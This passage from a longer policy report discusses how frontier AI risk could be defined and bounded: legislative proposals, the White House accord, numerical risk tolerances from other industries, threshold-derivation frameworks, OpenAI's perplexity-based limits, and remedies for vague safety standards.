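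| What could it block? | Release and internal use | Release, training and internal use |
| Who would evaluate models? | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay | Government agencies or third parties they authorise |
| What would happen to state laws? | Federal law would override several kinds | Federal law would be a minimum, and states could go further in many areas |

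The November standard would let the government act earlier, but it has the same problem as the Seoul commitments, because someone has to decide which risks are "unacceptable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the proposals "an early outline", so a later bill could still define the term. Representative Greg Casar considers the approach itself inadequate. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control.

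### The White House accord

Congress had not yet passed a frontier AI law when, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", under which the companies would voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls".

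"Robust" leaves as much to a company's judgement as "sufficient" or "appropriate" does in a framework. The accord is also weaker than SB 53 because a company that breaks it faces no fine. It might still have some legal effect in California, where a signatory that falsely claimed to have such controls could violate the ban on misleading statements. Amodei signed and welcomed the accord, but he also argued, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), that the public would be at risk if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments.

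## Could severe risk be defined precisely, and would that help?

Regulators of aviation and nuclear power publish numerical limits on the risk they will accept, which are more precise than words like "robust" and "sufficient". Several researchers want AI developers or their regulators to do the same.

### How other industries state their limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects risk tolerances from other industries, each of which sets limits on the probability of harm of a given severity.

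| Regulator | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration | A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| UK Health and Safety Commission, for transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
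| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, for fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

If a risk falls between the two UK nuclear figures, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Regulators call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

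The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. Under a limit of one such failure per billion flight hours, a single plane would have to fly non-stop for more than 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. But if the world's airlines together flew 50 million hours a year, the limit would allow one failure every 20 years. An AI developer would have to choose between a limit for each model and a limit for the whole company. If each of 20 models had a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total risk allowed would be about 1 in 500 a year.

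The last two rows of the table show that regulators can be precise and still disagree. For the same number of deaths, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and few systematically weighed costs against benefits. AI may have no comparable industry to copy limits from, so someone would have to decide how much risk its benefits justify.

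### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

A tester cannot observe a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could derive two measurable thresholds from such a figure. One is for what the model can do, measured by a "key risk indicator", and the other is for how well the safeguards work, measured by a "key control indicator".

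In a hypothetical example, a developer might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a biological attack that kills 1,000 people.

1. Its analysts estimate that five groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack.
2. Experts judge that a model scoring 70% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 500.
3. Without safeguards, the model would add a yearly risk of about 5 × 1/500, or 1 in 100.
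4. This is 100 times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop 99% of attempts.

Under the resulting rule, if a model scores 70% or more on the troubleshooting test, its safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts to get dangerous help from it. Testers can measure both the score and the share of attempts stopped.

Any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. If the best available safeguards stop only 95% of attempts, the residual risk is 5% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the tolerance. The developer must then improve its safeguards, keep the model's score below 70%, or publicly accept a higher risk.

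Campos and colleagues propose that a developer pause development if it cannot meet the safeguard threshold. They also suggest treating the risk tolerance as a budget that a company divides among sources of risk. A company that wanted to build a very capable coding model could allow more of its total risk to come from cyberattacks, but would have to allow less from other sources.

The second step of the example is the hardest. The researchers suggest surveying experts over several rounds, asking, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by 10 percentage points. But they concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

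### "Good, not perfect" thresholds

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that developers and regulators should not wait for reliable estimates before setting thresholds. They want thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of safety.

Their definition of intolerable risk is much broader than any developer's definition of severe harm. It includes economic loss, inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They made it this broad because harms such as discrimination can build up gradually and still do enormous damage. But people disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome, so the definition by itself would settle few cases.

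Their advice on measurement is more exact. They recommend graded scales of severity, with steps such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. They also propose a demanding test of whether a threshold is specific enough. Several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The instruction Ana and Ben had to apply in the first section would fail this test.

Some of the Berkeley thresholds might fail too. The CBRN weapons threshold concerns a model that is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as "something greater than detectable", which excludes tiny effects but does not settle whether a 30% improvement counts. Other thresholds contain an "x%" or "y%" for someone else to fill in. The researchers describe their work as a template and deliberately draw no red lines.

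They are clearer about uncertain results, recommending a larger study if the range of uncertainty includes the threshold. In the trial with 153 novices, the range included a doubling of success on a typical task. If a doubling were the threshold, the developer would have to test more people before claiming that the model was below it.

They also want a margin of safety, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. For these models, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to a human expert's ability.

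### Should the number decide?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions about a model. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they consider capabilities easier to measure than risk.

The limit would still be useful. Expected deaths or dollars provide a common unit for different dangers, so a company could discover that its cyber threshold tolerates ten times as much harm as its biological one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. And a limit on risk leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

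Koessler and colleagues would not necessarily stop a model's release if its estimated risk exceeded the limit. They suggest that the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable estimate. But if the estimate only "informs" the decision, the company keeps much of the discretion it has now, particularly since Koessler and colleagues accept that companies will also consider whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Requiring a company to notify its board or a regulator would constrain it more than requiring it to take the estimate into account.

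The two groups disagree about whether benefits can justify a higher limit on risk. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, although regulators may weigh benefits against smaller risks. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when setting the limit, so a more useful technology could be allowed more risk.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a post proposing industry-wide limits that depend on a measurement of the model instead of an estimate of risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote the post, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour setting the thresholds using a measure called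 perplexity, "alongside other evaluations". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, and the second column below converts his figures, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

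| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could reason productively in steps |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models with new abilities that he cannot yet name |

Perplexity measures a model's capability, not the danger it poses. Pachocki concedes that it does not directly correspond to any task people care about. The underlying model's score would also be the same whether OpenAI released the model behind strict safeguards or let anyone download it.

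Perplexity is an incomplete measure even of capability. Teaching a model to reason in steps makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI began treating some of its models as High in biology. A limit on perplexity alone could easily have missed that change.

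Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 80 on the logarithmic scale. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 125, their scores are 0.80 and 0.64, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a test text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

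The thresholds in current frameworks cover particular dangers, but Pachocki expects new abilities that developers may not be testing for. A limit on perplexity could make developers stop and look for them. It would also account for improvements in training methods, unlike a limit on computing power. These are good reasons to use perplexity to decide which models need closer examination, but not to define severe risk.

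The condition for passing the first limit is more closely related to danger. OpenAI wants it to focus on whether developers can monitor what a model is doing. This resembles the pairs that Campos and colleagues propose, with perplexity as the capability measure and monitoring as the safeguard, but there is no risk tolerance from which to derive either threshold. Neither threshold has been set yet, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki gave no first limit or date. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", and has not settled who would enforce them.

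### The case against precision

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. In the biological example above, suppose the estimates of the number of groups and the help each gets from the model could each be ten times too high or too low. The risk without safeguards could then be as low as 1 in 10,000 per year, which is within the tolerance, or as high as about one attack a year, which would require safeguards that stop 99.99% of attempts. A company could pick figures from this range to justify almost any level of protection.

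Koessler and colleagues share this worry and suggest asking different assessors to estimate different stages of an attack, such as planning it, acquiring materials and releasing the weapon. Someone who estimates only one stage cannot easily steer the total towards the answer the company wants. A vague definition still relies on such guesses but hides them, whereas others can dispute a written number.

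Companies can also game an exact limit. A developer could stop improving a model at 69% on the troubleshooting test, or divide one danger into several and apply the full limit to each. If it assessed five diseases separately and kept the risk from each just under 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be nearly 5 in 10,000. A single limit on the combined risk removes the benefit of dividing it. US regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of about the same total size. Lowering a threshold to add a margin of safety reduces the harm from a model that stays just below it, though companies can still aim for the new threshold.

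Some details are safer to publish than others. An attacker learns nothing useful from a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, but a threat scenario that explains where most weapons projects fail could be very useful to them. Published test questions could also end up in a model's training data. Developers could publish their tolerances and pass marks, and show the scenarios and questions only to vetted reviewers.

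Finally, the first numbers may be wrong, though this is more likely for test scores than for definitions of harm. Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, so a threshold of 70% on a particular test may soon mean little. A thousand deaths, by contrast, will be just as bad in ten years. A developer could therefore make its tolerance hard to change and revise its test thresholds often, as long as it derived each new threshold from the same tolerance.

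### When a vague standard can still bind

A promise can be binding without being precise. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of this for a rule before people act, while a court does it for a standard afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, so it is most worthwhile when similar situations come up often.

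Companies release few frontier models, and each brings new problems, so Kaplow's argument gives some support to standards. But "reasonable care" binds drivers because someone else ultimately decides what it means. The same is true of the nuclear industry's ALARP principle. Its test, "grossly disproportionate", is no more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", and critics call ALARP vague. But a regulator or court can reject a nuclear operator's interpretation, whereas OpenAI's own leadership interprets its framework.

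| | The developer interprets the wording | Someone else interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact wording** | Outsiders can spot a breach if they can see the test results | The developer has little room to evade the limit, even if the number is a bad one |
| **Vague wording** | The developer can defend almost any decision | The developer is bound, but cannot be sure in advance what will be enough |

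Standards have a drawback for catastrophes, because a court that finds the safeguards unreasonable after an attack is too late to prevent it. Someone outside the developer would need to interpret the standard before the model is released. Raman and colleagues favour a system in which the developer must present evidence that its model is safe and the government has the expertise to check that evidence.

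### Four partial remedies

A developer could make its definitions clearer without settling on a probability. The easiest way is to add examples close to the boundary. Anthropic's example of an existential threat is far from it. If Ana and Ben's company had written that a poisoning with 300 deaths is severe and one with 30 is not, both would have known that a toxin attack on a large crowd was in scope. The company could also give two teams the same invented cases to classify and rewrite the definition wherever the teams disagreed.

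Publishing the reasoning behind each determination would let outsiders check whether a company interprets its framework's wording consistently. If OpenAI had explained why a refusal rate of 91.5% was enough for Astra, it would have had to justify accepting a lower rate for a similar model later. Publishing the reasoning works less well when the most important evidence is secret, as in METR's study of Anthropic.

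Having outsiders make the determination does the most to address a company's conflict of interest. There is also a practical reason to involve governments, since Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about attackers. In the biological example, the developer could measure the model's test score, but its figure of five groups a year trying to misuse the model would be a guess. A government might have a better estimate. However, outside judges would need expertise, access to the model, and some check on abuse of their power.

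A record of changes, with a reason for each, would be more useful if the company also applied the old wording to its newest models for a while. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 below a threshold that it had revised a month earlier. If Anthropic also reported whether the model would have been below the old threshold, readers would know whether the revision had changed the result.
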